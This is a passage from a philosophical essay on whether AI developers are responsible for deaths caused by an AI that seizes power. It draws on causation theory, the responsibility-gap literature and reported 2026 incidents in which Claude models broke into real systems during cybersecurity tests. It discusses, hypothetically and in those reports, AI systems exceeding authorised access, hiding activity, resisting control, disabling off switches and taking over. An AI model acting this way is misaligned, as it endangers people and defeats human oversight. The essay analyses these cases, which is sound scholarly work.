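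The AI's choice in the seizure case fits much of Hart and Honoré's formula. It is deliberate, because it follows from a plan, and informed, because the AI knows better than its developers what is about to happen. The AI and its developers are also not acting together. It is harder to say whether the choice is "free", because Hart and Honoré had adult humans in mind. Glanville Williams, a criminal lawyer who defended the same idea, required the second person to be of responsible age and sound mind. Suppose for now that the AI meets whatever the equivalent requirement is for an AI.

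### Causing, doing and being to blame

The reply "but the AI decided" could mean that the developers did not cause the deaths, that they did not do the killing, or that they are less to blame for the deaths. The defence seems stronger than it is when people confuse these three claims.

The claim about causing is the weakest. Some philosophers have thought that nobody can cause another person's free act, because either that person's own will controls it or someone else's does. Joel Feinberg rejected this in "Causing Voluntary Actions", an early response to Hart and Honoré. He thought that people often trigger each other's voluntary actions, sometimes without knowing it. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, points out that ordinary conversation would make little sense if people couldn't do this. When a tourist asks the way, the question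 causes a passer-by to give directions, although the passer-by was free to walk on. Developers who train and release an AI cause what it does at least as much as the tourist causes the passer-by to give directions.

Feinberg thinks the second person's act can also belong to the first, to a greater or lesser degree. Du Bois-Pedain explains that Feinberg compares people to guns with lighter or heavier triggers. If a slight, commonplace stimulus sets a person off, most of the explanation lies in that person, so the act is mainly theirs. If it took an overwhelming stimulus, the act belongs partly to whoever supplied it. Feinberg also thinks that the more "expectable" the second person's behaviour is, the less it breaks the first person's link to the outcome, whether or not the behaviour is voluntary. On du Bois-Pedain's reading, behaviour is expectable if it is the sort of thing people do, or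 if the first person had special information about how this particular person would react.

These two measures can give different results for an AI. The trigger is slight, since customers give the AI ordinary work and it responds by taking control of everything. This suggests that the takeover is explained mostly by the AI's own dispositions, although the developers trained those dispositions into it and may be answerable for that too. How expectable the takeover was depends on what the developers knew, and a company can sincerely hope that its model is safe while having good evidence that it might not be.

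Blomberg uses a pair of cases to separate doing from blame. In the first, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered Omar's partner, but Omar believes the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, expecting a 0.8 chance that Mouzone will die as a result. Omar could resist his desire for revenge, but he freely decides to kill Mouzone and shoots him. In the second case, Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, again with a 0.8 chance of success.

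Blomberg argues that Stringer is fully to blame for the killing in both cases, though he doesn't insist that Stringer killed Mouzone in both. Perhaps the word "kill" doesn't apply when another person's intentional act comes in between. But someone can be responsible for a killing he didn't commit, so "I didn't do it" is often a good excuse, but not always.

His argument begins with the shooting. Even when Stringer shoots, he directly controls only the movement of his finger, and a bird might fly into the bullet's path. We hold him responsible for the death because he intended and foresaw that moving his finger would bring it about, and it happened roughly as he expected. The same is true when he moves his lips instead. Omar's decision is one more step between Stringer's movement and the death, and Stringer counted on it.

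One reply is that Stringer's link to the death, which runs through Omar, is not robust enough to make him a killer. The philosophers Fred Dretske and Marius Usher think that an agent controls a result only if the link between them would survive small changes in the circumstances. Omar, for example, might see a police car outside Mouzone's house and go home. Blomberg answers that robust links matter mainly because they make results easier to foresee, and Stringer can foresee this one anyway. Developers differ from Stringer in that they lack his foresight, but the reply about robustness would be of little use to them. An AI that is trying to take control looks for another route when something blocks it, so its presence may make the outcome less dependent on circumstances than a bullet's flight is.

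Blame doesn't come in a fixed amount that people have to share out. Blomberg calls the view that it does the "pie model" and cites Michael Zimmerman's 1985 article on intervening agents among its critics. Omar's guilt doesn't reduce Stringer's. Likewise, even if an AI were fully to blame for a massacre, its developers would be exactly as blameworthy as their own conduct made them.

That leaves open how blameworthy the developers are, because Stringer wants a death and they don't. Blomberg limits his main argument to harms that the first person intends. He finds it plausible that someone can also be responsible for wrongdoing that they recklessly or negligently lead another person to commit, but thinks that they are then less than fully to blame. One of his examples, taken from the philosopher Holly Smith, is closer to the developers' position. A doctor carelessly fails to tell a colleague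 about a recent finding that the usual treatment for premature babies has a harmful side effect. The colleague uses the treatment and it harms a baby. Blomberg blames the doctor for the colleague's use of the treatment as well as for the harm. Developers who don't tell customers about a dangerous test result are in the doctor's position if the customers then connect the AI to their servers. The customers' decision is voluntary but uninformed, so even on Hart and Honoré's view it would not break the link between the developers and the harm.

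### A dilemma for the developers

If the AI is a mechanism, no other agent's decision comes between the developers and the deaths, and the developers do harm through it. If it is a responsible agent, it kills people, but the developers contributed by making and releasing it. Either way, they had a part in causing the deaths and did more than fail to prevent them.

Still, the second possibility would be better for developers, because if they only contribute to killing, they may not need as strong a justification as killers do. A murderer's parents have not killed anyone, and neither has the shopkeeper who sold the knife. Shops may sell kitchen knives even though a few customers will eventually stab someone, but nobody may stab a few people to keep a kitchen shop open. How strong the justification has to be depends on the contribution. A shopkeeper needs a stronger one if she has just heard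 the customer threaten his wife, and someone who hires an assassin is no better than a killer.

The dilemma rules out the claim that the developers merely allowed the deaths, but it doesn't prove that they killed anyone. They might try to escape the dilemma by arguing that the AI is enough of an agent to break the link between them and the deaths, but not enough of one to be answerable itself. The result would be a responsibility gap, a harm done by a machine for which no human seems to meet the usual conditions of blame.

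The two halves of this defence don't fit together well. We stop at the stranger with the petrol partly because the stranger can answer for the fire. Animals and very young children act too, but people generally take them to lack the capacities that responsibility requires, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes. A man who gives a toddler a loaded pistol in a crowded room can't excuse himself by saying that the toddler chose to pull the trigger. The same is true of someone who releases a hungry tiger in a playground and says that the tiger chose whom to attack.

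Some people would say that the man with the tiger killed the children, and others would prefer to say that he got them killed. But it would be very strange if the constraint against killing had an exception for people who use tigers, so the disagreement seems to be about the word "kill" and not about whether the constraint applies to him.

Planning is not what makes people answerable, so the AI's ability to plan a campaign lasting months doesn't show that it is responsible, though it may make the AI seem more like the stranger with the petrol than like a tiger. Blomberg lists conditions that he thinks are together enough for moral responsibility, including direct control over what one does, awareness of its moral significance, a capacity for feelings such as guilt and indignation, and values that one did not acquire through manipulation that bypassed one's reasoning. An AI could have the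 control and perhaps the awareness. Whether it could feel guilt is much less clear, and developers who say that its values are its own have to explain why training doesn't count as manipulation. Blomberg doesn't claim that every condition is necessary, so an AI that failed some of them might still be responsible.

### Acting through a machine

Another way to approach the middle ground is to ask when someone does harm through a thing. In Quinn's example Rescue III, a train is taking a rescuer to save five people in imminent danger, and the rescuer sees a man trapped on the track ahead. The rescuer could stop the train by pulling a cord, but freeing the man would take too long to save the five. Quinn thinks letting the train run on violates the constraint against doing harm, even though the rescuer only has to sit still. The rescuer controls the train and wants it to keep going for the sake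 of the five. Quinn sees "a kind of complicity" in this combination, because by deliberately not stopping the train, the rescuer in a sense has it continue.

On this account, a person does harm through an object if they control the object and intend the action by which it does the harm, even if they don't intend the harm itself. The rescuer would be glad if the man rolled clear, but intends the train to go forward, and that movement kills him.

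The developers intend the AI to run but not to seize power, and once it resists them they no longer control it. They could meet Quinn's condition about intention only if working for customers and seizing power were the same action, as going forward and running the man over are for the train. But the AI could have kept working without attacking anyone. So on Quinn's conditions, the developers do not act through the AI once it has escaped their control. They did release it, though, and Quinn counts the release as an action of theirs that contributed to the deaths.

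Woollard's cases of the rolling log and the frightened driver count against this view. If she is right that the driver does harm without intending it, the developers can't clear themselves just by showing that they never wanted the AI to take over.

In the driver's case, it matters that we identify the driver with the car. Woollard suggests that this may be partly a convention, but one so familiar that we no longer notice it. If people adopted one of the new conventions she has in mind for driverless cars, the constraint against doing harm would really apply to what such a car did.

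In Woollard's theory, the constraint against killing rests on each person's ownership of their own body, which is a firmer basis than convention. She originally limited the constraint to harm by other agents because a right not to be hit by falling trees would be either meaningless, since trees can't respect it, or a right to have other people protect us from trees, which would give each of us authority over their bodies and belongings. A right not to be run over by somebody's driverless car has neither problem. A convention must also make sense given what we already mean by action, and its practical results must be acceptable. Her case of the car on its way to hospital rules out a convention that gives pedestrians no protection.

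A convention about cars can develop as people learn from one accident after another. After a successful AI takeover, people may not get to settle anything, so they would need the convention beforehand. Everyone at risk has an obvious reason to want a convention that counts developers as doing what their AI does, and developers have an obvious reason to object. Until people settle the matter, Woollard's view allows that there may be no fact either way about whether the developers do what the AI does.

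### Landslides, companies and bad luck

Philosophers also disagree about what sort of thing the machine is. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves, whose argument Woollard discusses, imagine a scale from intentional human acts to natural disasters such as earthquakes, and put autonomous machines nearer the earthquakes. In their view, an agent must act intentionally, which means acting for a reason. That requires attitudes such as belief and desire, which require consciousness. They think machines lack consciousness, at least for the immediate future, so nobody can properly blame a machine, although its effects can be good or bad.

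If they are right, the AI can't be an intervening agent, just as a landslide can't take over the responsibility of the person who set it off. They also say that designing and deploying a machine that will kill a woman called Agatha is hardly less wrong than killing her oneself. But as Woollard notes, they are thinking of someone who deliberately programs a machine to violate rights. It isn't clear what they would say about the developers in the seizure case, who fail to make sure that their machine won't violate rights.

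The philosopher Christian List takes nearly the opposite view. He starts from theories on which a company can be an agent without having a mind in the ordinary sense, as long as it works in the right way, with states that play the roles of beliefs and desires. By that standard a driverless car already counts as an intentional agent, and List thinks engineers could feasibly build one that makes moral judgements and is responsible for what it does. An AI of this kind could kill people in the full sense of the word. But the comparison with companies does little to excuse developers, because we often hold both a company and its directors responsible for a disaster.

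The word "agent" can also mean much less than this. Floridi and Sanders call a machine a moral agent if its actions have outcomes that we care about, so even an email program would count. Woollard rightly says that we can't tell from agency in this thin sense whether the constraint against doing harm applies. We also can't tell from it whether a machine's choice breaks the link between its developers and the harm it does.

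Even if machines are more like earthquakes, it is hard to accept that the people they kill are simply unlucky. An AI that has no duties can't breach one, so its victims have no more complaint against it than someone struck by lightning has against the lightning. But people put an autonomous machine on the road, or on the internet, and expected to benefit. If the wind sets a trolley rolling, whoever it hits is unlucky, because no one is responsible for its moving. If we call the machine's victims unlucky too, we give up the usual reason for thinking that someone owes their families compensation or at least an explanation.

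If a machine with no duties could violate the victims' rights, so could a falling boulder. It seems more natural to look for the breach of duty among the people who decided to build the machine and let it act. We may not find one, since they might have taken every reasonable precaution, but the machine's lack of duties gives us no reason to stop looking.

### The intrusions of 2026

In 2026, AI models broke into real computer systems during tests, and the reports that followed divide up responsibility for the incidents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* in July. In September it added a fourth incident and a much longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information.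 The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a configuration error in a test environment that an outside partner had built.

Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise anyway, and attacked it. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system and stopped once it concluded the target was real, though it usually carried on when researchers reran parts of the test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

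Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public repository for the programming language Python, after trying many ways to get the email account it needed to register. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

Both reports describe Claude as the one who did these things, but they differ about what went wrong. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to give the model the aims and conduct its developers want. It said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said they believed. It now found "biased reasoning"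 and "recklessness" in their behaviour. It still called the configuration error the "proximate cause", but admitted that it had probably been a mistake to leave some exercises out of Mythos 5's training. These exercises reward a model for accepting failure instead of getting round an obstacle, and Anthropic left them out partly because employees found the version without them much more usable.

These attributions are compatible, as critics of the pie model would expect. Claude broke in, someone misconfigured the test, and Anthropic trained the model badly. Hart and Honoré's view suggests that the "proximate cause" is the last deliberate act before the harm. Here that act was the model's, yet Anthropic applied the term to an earlier error in setting up the test. Perhaps it did not regard the model as the kind of agent whose choices break the causal link between other people's acts and the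 harm.

However, Anthropic uses "recklessness" in its engineering report to mean a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could lead to harm. This describes the model's behavior, and one can accept the description without thinking that the model deserves resentment.

It is also doubtful that these break-ins were "informed" in Hart and Honoré's sense. Opus 4.7 apparently took the attack to be authorised. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, although there are reasons to question its sincerity. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly written this about 1 per cent of the time. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the target was real, the model acknowledged the possibility in writing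 more often but continued about as often as before. It abandoned its original route to uploading the package only when the record stated outright that the host was live on the public internet.

If the models were sincerely mistaken, the intrusions are more like another of Blomberg's cases, in which Stringer fabricates evidence against Mouzone and Omar kills Mouzone because of it. Most people would hold Stringer responsible for that killing. Anthropic and its partner did not lie to the models, but they gave them false information and told them to attack. According to Anthropic, none of the models pursued a goal beyond its assigned task. The AI in the seizure case has aims of its own and no false belief to excuse it, so the incidents are weak evidence about how we should judge a takeover.

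A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, is closer to the developers' case in one respect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions. The testers chose to let the model onto the internet without choosing what it would do there, much as developers release an AI without choosing what it will do.

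### An AI that resists control

Woollard, List, and Talbot and his colleagues wrote mainly about driverless cars and other machines with limited tasks, which don't usually fight the people in charge of them. Some of their points still apply to an AI takeover. For instance, the victims' claim against being killed is no weaker when the machine disobeys.

Other parts don't carry over. We identify drivers with their cars because a car normally goes where its driver steers it. It is much harder to identify developers with an AI that is locking them out of their own servers. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whom Woollard also discusses, argues that we should design autonomous machines so that people can adjust them and switch them off. The machine then acts under supervision, and we can hold its supervisors responsible, as we do in human hierarchies. An AI that disables its off switch is no longer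 under that kind of supervision, so Nyholm's model applies to the developers only until they lose control.

An AI's resistance to control does not make its developers less responsible for the deaths it causes, even if its actions seem less like theirs the harder it fights them. Being hard to control is not the same as being answerable. If a laboratory engineered a virus that escaped and turned out to resist every known treatment, we would not think the resistance made the laboratory less responsible for the deaths. Evidence that the AI understood the moral reasons against killing and could have acted on them would help the developers. The defence that the AI made its own decision therefore works best for developers who succeeded in making a morally competent agent that then chose to do wrong. It works worst for those who made something powerful with no moral understanding, even though they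 are the developers we would expect to rely on it.

Feinberg's point about expectable behaviour also becomes more damaging as evidence accumulates. When Anthropic tested its models in a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. These figures don't measure how often such actions would happen in ordinary use, because the testing program was designed to provoke them and the models acted harmfully only after correctly concluding that some or all of what they saw was fake. Still, developers who know of such results and release a more capable model can't claim that harmful choices by an AI are unheard of, though they can still say that they did not want the model to take control.

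## Are developers answerable for the character of an agent they made?

When Stringer tells Omar who murdered his partner, he provokes a man who already has his own history, abilities and loyalties. Similarly, a shopkeeper who sells a knife to a violent customer did not make him violent. Developers, by contrast, create the agent itself. Their training produces the AI's powers and partly shapes its aims, including the ones nobody chose. If developers say that the AI's own character explains the killing, they are citing something they produced.

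That doesn't yet make them answerable for it. Parents also produce agents, and we rarely blame them for what their adult children do.

### Parents

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be responsible if an autonomous military aircraft deliberately bombed soldiers who had surrendered. He thinks blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do "once they have left their care". Most people share this view of parents. *Parental Obligations*, an encyclopedia article, gives the usual reason: adults are independent moral agents. If a man of thirty murders a stranger, we don't put his mother on trial, although she brought him into the world and probably shaped him more than anyone else did.

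So someone can make an agent and influence its character without being to blame for its crimes, and this is true of developers as well as parents. But parents give up control of their children because the children have a right to run their own lives and can usually be held responsible for their actions by then. A company decides when to release its AI, and does so for its own purposes. Parents can also expect a child to grow up much like other people, few of whom commit murder, while developers of a new kind of agent have no such record to rely on.

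The excuse has limits even for parents. A father who taught his son to kill, or gave him a rifle knowing that he was planning a massacre, can't excuse himself by saying that his son had left home. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, observes that when an adult commits a violent crime, it would seem wrong for his parents merely to condemn him as a stranger might, unless they were estranged. Even if the parents are blameless, people expect something like remorse, an apology or an explanation from them.

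*The Endless Umbilical Cord* (2018) argues that parents have lifelong duties to their children because creating a child exposes it to life's risks, and people who expose others to risk must often limit the damage and compensate for it. AI developers expose everyone else to the risks of their AI. If the principle is sound, developers have lasting duties to all those people, even if the AI has become independent.

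### Child soldiers

Sparrow also compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children can make many kinds of decision, so a commander who sends them into battle does not fully control them. But they don't fully understand the moral significance of killing, and we can't properly punish them for it. Sparrow says that when a child army kills civilians, nobody is responsible. He thinks some entities fall between simple devices and full moral agents. They are too independent for us to attribute their actions to whoever set them in motion, but not developed enough to be responsible themselves. He expects military robots to remain in this category for the foreseeable future.

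This is hard to accept. Sparrow himself says that using child soldiers is wrong partly because it puts decisions about life and death in the hands of those who can't answer for them. The commander commits this wrong, and civilian deaths are among its most predictable results. Even if he had ordered the children to spare civilians and sincerely hoped they would obey, few people would think this cleared him, because his lack of control over armed children is part of what we blame him for.

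Developers who release a powerful AI that has little moral understanding are in a similar position. But the commander wants the children to kill somebody, even if he doesn't want them to kill civilians, while a company that builds an office assistant wants no violence at all. We are also angry at the commander partly because he has wronged the children, and we may doubt that training an AI wrongs it in the same way. However, the commander has less influence on the children's characters than developers have on an AI's, because he didn't create the children or give them their basic dispositions.

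### God and free creatures

Philosophers of religion have argued for centuries about whether God is responsible for the wrongs his creatures do. According to the free will defence, a good and all-powerful God might allow evil because a world of creatures who freely choose between right and wrong is better than a world of puppets. On this view, not even God could make creatures free and also guarantee that they would choose well. Alvin Plantinga, who gave the best-known modern version, argued that for all we know, every free creature God could have made would have done something wrong.

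J. L. Mackie objected that if someone can freely choose well on one occasion, there is no contradiction in someone freely choosing well every time, so God could have made only people who do. Other critics say that a creator who foresees exactly what a murderer will do, and creates him anyway, shares responsibility for the murder. Some believers reply that even God cannot know free choices in advance, so God took a risk in making free creatures.

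Developers might borrow this defence, saying that they gave the AI independence because independence is worth having, and that the possibility of terrible choices comes with it. But the defence works only if the creature's freedom is valuable enough to justify the evil. A company wants its AI to act without supervision because that is useful to customers, and it would gladly remove the AI's ability to choose massacre if it knew how. The deaths would then result from the developers' limited skill, and nobody would have gained a valuable freedom that could justify them.

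Developers can at least reply to Mackie, as an all-powerful God couldn't, that they may not know how to make an AI that always chooses well. But they could wait until they know how before building one.

Another difference is that in traditional theology, unlike in the developers' case, God gave the victims their lives and can make up for their suffering after death. Developers also lack God's foreknowledge, so they are much more like the God who takes a risk than the one who foresees every murder. Whether that God, or a developer, acted well depends on how large the risk was and what it was for.

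### Diana and Ernie

The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined a goddess, Diana, who creates a person in order to bring about a certain event thirty years later. Her universe is deterministic, which means that the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. From what she knows, she works out how to assemble a zygote, or fertilised egg, that will grow into a man who brings the event about, and she places it in a woman called Mary. Thirty years later the man, Ernie, is a sane and self-controlled adult. He considers the act that will bring about the event, judges that it is best and does it.

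Mele used the case to state an argument about free will. The first premise is that Ernie is not responsible for anything, because of how Diana produced him. The second is that his origin doesn't differ in any important way from that of anyone else in a deterministic universe. If both are true, nobody in such a universe is responsible for anything. Mele is undecided about the first premise.

In *The Zygote Argument remixed*, Fischer begins instead with an ordinary couple, John and Mary, whose contraception fails. Their son, Ernie, performs the same act thirty years later. His parents' attempt to avoid having him doesn't change how responsible Ernie is. Fischer thinks it also wouldn't matter if they had wanted him, or even if they had conceived him at that exact moment so that he would perform the act. So replacing the couple with Diana makes no difference either. In another version, a random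 number generator determines which woman will receive a zygote, and a robot with no goals implants it, but Ernie is just as responsible. Fischer admits that someone who starts with Diana may be led to the opposite conclusion, and calls the result a stalemate.

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, takes a view of machines closer to Mele's first premise. A machine may choose what to do, but its designers have already determined the beliefs and desires behind the choice. Courtenage compares this to covert manipulation, which excuses a person from responsibility, and concludes that the machine is excused too. However, a sufficiently abstract design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible.

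That exception may be less useful than it looks to developers who gave their AI only general guidance. An AI chooses neither the aims that training produces by accident nor the aims that somebody planned, so it is hard to see why it should be more answerable for the accidental ones. Fischer's case of the robot supports this, because Ernie's responsibility depends on his capacities when he acts, and chance doesn't improve them.

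The argument about free will concerns Ernie's responsibility, but we can also ask about Diana's. If the act is a murder, Diana is as guilty as any murderer, whether or not Ernie is guilty too. John and Mary also brought a murderer into existence, but they are not guilty. Diana is therefore guilty because she chose the murder and made Ernie to commit it.

Developers who train an AI to get rid of humanity, as in the worst form of the replacement case, are in a position close to Diana's. In the seizure case, developers pick the data and rewards but not the act, and the training produces aims that they can't fully predict or inspect. They are more like a less gifted goddess who wants a child who will cure a disease. Her method produces brilliant people, but she has reason to think that it sometimes produces mass murderers, and she can't tell from a zygote which kind of person it will become.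 If her Ernie becomes a mass murderer, she can truthfully say that she never picked the murders, but she did pick the method despite having reason to think it could produce a murderer.

### Is not knowing an excuse?

On the usual account, which Goetze sets out, a person is to blame for a harm only if they caused it, had some control over whether it happened, and knew or should have known that their actions could lead to it. Philosophers disagree about when someone should have known. Michael Zimmerman thinks ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from an earlier act that the person knew was wrong. George Sher thinks people can be to blame without ever realising they are doing wrong, provided their ignorance comes from the beliefs, desires and dispositions that make them who they are.

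If a company cancels a safety test to meet a launch date, knowing that this is wrong, Sher and Zimmerman can both blame it for what it fails to learn. They may disagree about a company whose staff are so enthusiastic that they never think to check their AI for dangerous aims. Sher can blame the staff because their ignorance comes from their own outlook. Zimmerman's view excuses them unless they knowingly did wrong earlier, which seems too generous to people who have put everyone else in danger.

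Most developers of advanced AI can't claim this kind of innocence, because they know that they don't know what aims training has produced. A driver in thick fog should slow down because she can't see whether there is a child in the road. If she speeds on and hits a child, she can't excuse herself by saying she couldn't have seen him. Similarly, developers who can't tell what aims an AI has have a reason to keep it away from servers, money and machinery.

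It may also matter whether the developers could have discovered the danger. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants judged a developer about equally whether it had ignored evaluation results for profit or had never run the evaluations. This is reasonable if the developer avoided the evaluations because it feared the results, but less so if no available test would have revealed the danger. In that case, skipping the tests made no difference to what the developer knew, and the question is whether it should have released a system that nobody could check.

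This reasoning doesn't make every inventor or parent blameworthy. Nobody foresees all the effects of a new technology, and all parents know that their child could conceivably become a murderer, but inventors and parents don't usually have specific reason to fear that their invention or child will kill most people. Developers who have seen AI models acquire aims that nobody chose and break into real systems do have some reason to fear a loss of control. Their ignorance of a particular model's aims excuses them only if it was reasonable to go ahead without knowing.

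### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that no one can fairly be blamed for some of the harm that learning machines do. Traditionally, he explains, a manufacturer specifies how a machine will behave. If the machine behaves that way, its operator answers for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer does. A machine that keeps learning doesn't fit this arrangement, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.

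One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer built the lift correctly, but a lift that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Another example is a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping and then runs into a small child.

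In traditional software, a programmer wrote every instruction and could find and correct mistakes. The knowledge in a neural network is spread across many numerical weights, and Matthias thought people could only infer it from how the network behaved in tests. Researchers can now read some of what happens inside a network, but not reliably enough to list its aims. Matthias wrote that the programmer turns from a coder into a "creator of software organisms". He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

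In a footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but calls this "a different point". It is the main point for an AI takeover, because developers can be to blame for releasing an AI if they could foresee that its behaviour would be unpredictable, even if they couldn't have predicted its particular plan. Matthias's claim that we can't do without learning machines is also much less persuasive when the possible harm is the death of most people than when it is a missed meeting.

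Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, develops this reply into a theory. On this theory, people who delegate a task to a machine are responsible for the results because they chose to delegate, even if they later lose control or can't foresee what it will do. This applies to those who designed and approved the machine as well as the person who uses it. Porter treats blame as a separate question. They are to blame if they were negligent, but also if their purpose didn't justify the risk they imposed on others.

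A critic could say that nobody delegated a takeover to the AI. If I hire a bookkeeper and he murders a client, I'm not responsible for the murder merely because I hired him. This defence is fair for many customers, who only gave the AI work, but it is weaker for the developers, who made the AI and recommended it to everyone.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the responsibility gap a "mirage". On this view, a system either has the full capacity to govern itself by norms or has none of it. Current AI has none, so all the responsibility falls on those who design, deploy and operate it. But lightning isn't responsible for the people it kills either, and that doesn't make anyone else responsible. We still need a reason to blame the humans, such as a careless release.

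Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks there is too much responsibility for harm caused by AI. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous for the driver to say that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an answer because he caused the death and drivers have a duty to guard against that kind of harm. When a driverless lorry kills someone, Kiener finds many people who meet both conditions among its engineers, testers and users.

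This is a good account of why grieving families may demand an explanation from people who were not at fault. But it doesn't remove the gap that worried Matthias, because someone can owe an answer without deserving blame. Kiener's driver, for example, can escape blame by showing that he took proper care.

### Taking responsibility without being to blame

Goetze accepts that there may be nobody to blame when an autonomous system does harm, but argues that its makers must still take responsibility for it. If a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner, we expect the parents to apologise and help clean up, even though they didn't do it. Goetze explains this by "moral entanglement", a relationship in which it is unclear where one agent's agency ends and another's behaviour begins. Developers are entangled with an AI because they select its training data, set its rewards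 and judge when training is complete. If the AI does harm, they should respond much as they would if they were at fault, for instance by making amends, explaining what happened and correcting the system.

For ordinary accidents this seems right. After a takeover, however, most of the people the developers owed an apology would be dead, and the developers probably would be too. Any survivors would be unable to correct the system. So if developers have a duty to take responsibility for a takeover, they have to fulfill almost all of it before release.

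In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high enough standing could sign a "blank check", agreeing beforehand to answer for whatever a military robot does. This may be fairer than blaming an officer who never agreed to it, and it would give a military court someone to hold to account. But no executive could adequately answer for the deaths of most of humanity, and accepting responsibility wouldn't make it permissible to put people at risk without their consent.

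If there were a responsibility gap, it might even count against the developers. Sparrow thinks that respect for enemies in war requires that someone can be responsible for killing them, so it is wrong to use weapons if nobody could be responsible for the killings they carry out. People who are not at war with anyone are presumably owed at least as much. On this view, developers who argue that nobody could be to blame for what their AI does have given a reason not to release it.

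### Divided or undivided blame

Recent work on AI agents, systems that act for people with little supervision, focuses less on a single unpredictable machine than on the number of people and programs involved. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that no user, developer or deployer fully controls what an agent does, which makes it hard to blame any one individual. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds that under current designs, responsibility is neither clearly attributable nor enforceable. It could lie with the agent's owner, the user whose request triggered the action, the organisation that deployed the agent, or the developers who gave it unrestricted access to a computer. Agents also trigger each other's actions. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility may become so diffuse that it loses its force.

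This is a serious problem for investigators and courts, but it isn't a responsibility gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) illustrates the difference with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody checked them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. It may be impossible to say exactly how responsible each person was, but it doesn't follow that nobody was responsible.

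If the critics of the pie model are right, blame doesn't have to be divided into shares among the people responsible. When two people together push a boulder onto a third and kill him, neither can plead that he did only half of the killing. Compensation does have to be divided, because the victims' families should not collect the same money several times over.

Sparrow's argument for a responsibility gap depends on the claim that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for its actions. Stringer and Diana are both counterexamples.

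It is harder to say whether an AI could itself be fully to blame. Sparrow thinks we can hold something responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment requires suffering of a kind that moves us. For a machine to meet this condition, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it if we punished it and then discovered it was innocent. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also treats the ability to be affected by other people's reactions as a condition of responsibility, but doesn't rule out that a machine could one day have it. Porter thinks a future system that had learned real concern for others might bear a little responsibility.

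If the AI in the seizure case did meet these conditions, its guilt would not reduce the developers' guilt, just as Omar's does not reduce Stringer's. If the AI lacked moral capacities, the developers would not take on the blame it would otherwise have had, although they may deserve more blame for releasing something without those capacities.

The same reasoning applies within a company. An executive who overrules the safety staff is no less to blame because a thousand engineers worked on the model. An engineer who tuned one harmless component isn't much to blame merely because the model went on to kill most people. But if blame doesn't come in a fixed amount, the total may not match the size of the disaster. In the drift case, thousands of managers and officials might each have been a little careless, and humanity could lose control of its future without anyone having done anything terrible.

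## What if the developers could still stop the AI and do not?

Developers act when they train and release an AI, but once it is running, they can contribute to a disaster by doing nothing. In the seizure case, the company keeps monitoring its model after release. Suppose it finds that the AI has been collecting passwords it doesn't need and hiding some of its activity. The AI has not hurt anyone yet, and the company could still switch it off. The managers discuss this and leave it on, and three months later most people are dead.

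If we look only at those three months, the managers seem to have allowed harm. A visitor who noticed the same signs and walked past the off switch would also have allowed it. But few people would judge the two the same way, because the danger came from the managers' own company.

### The poisoned teapot

The philosopher Jason Hanna designed a case with this structure, which Unruh (2021) calls Poisoner in *Letting Climate Change*. One morning, a woman puts lethal poison in a teapot from which a man drinks every afternoon. She still has time to warn him. If she keeps quiet, she lets her earlier act become a killing, but she does not commit a second one. Philosophers call this letting oneself do harm.

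Hanna uses two tests to find out how bad it is to let oneself do harm. In the first, the poisoner can either warn the man or save five strangers from drowning. Someone who can save either one person or five should normally save the five, but it seems that the poisoner must warn the man. So letting oneself do harm is harder to justify than ordinary cases of letting someone die.

In the second test, five people are about to drink the tea. The poisoner can reach them in time only by driving over an unconscious stranger lying on a narrow mountain road. If failing to warn them were equivalent to killing them, she would be choosing between killing one person and killing five, and she should kill the one. Yet it seems she must not drive over the stranger. So letting oneself do harm is easier to justify than doing harm now.

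The first test counts against a company that leaves a dangerous AI running so that it can give the profits to charity. Even if the money saves more lives than the AI is likely to take, the company should deal with the danger it created before it helps people facing other dangers.

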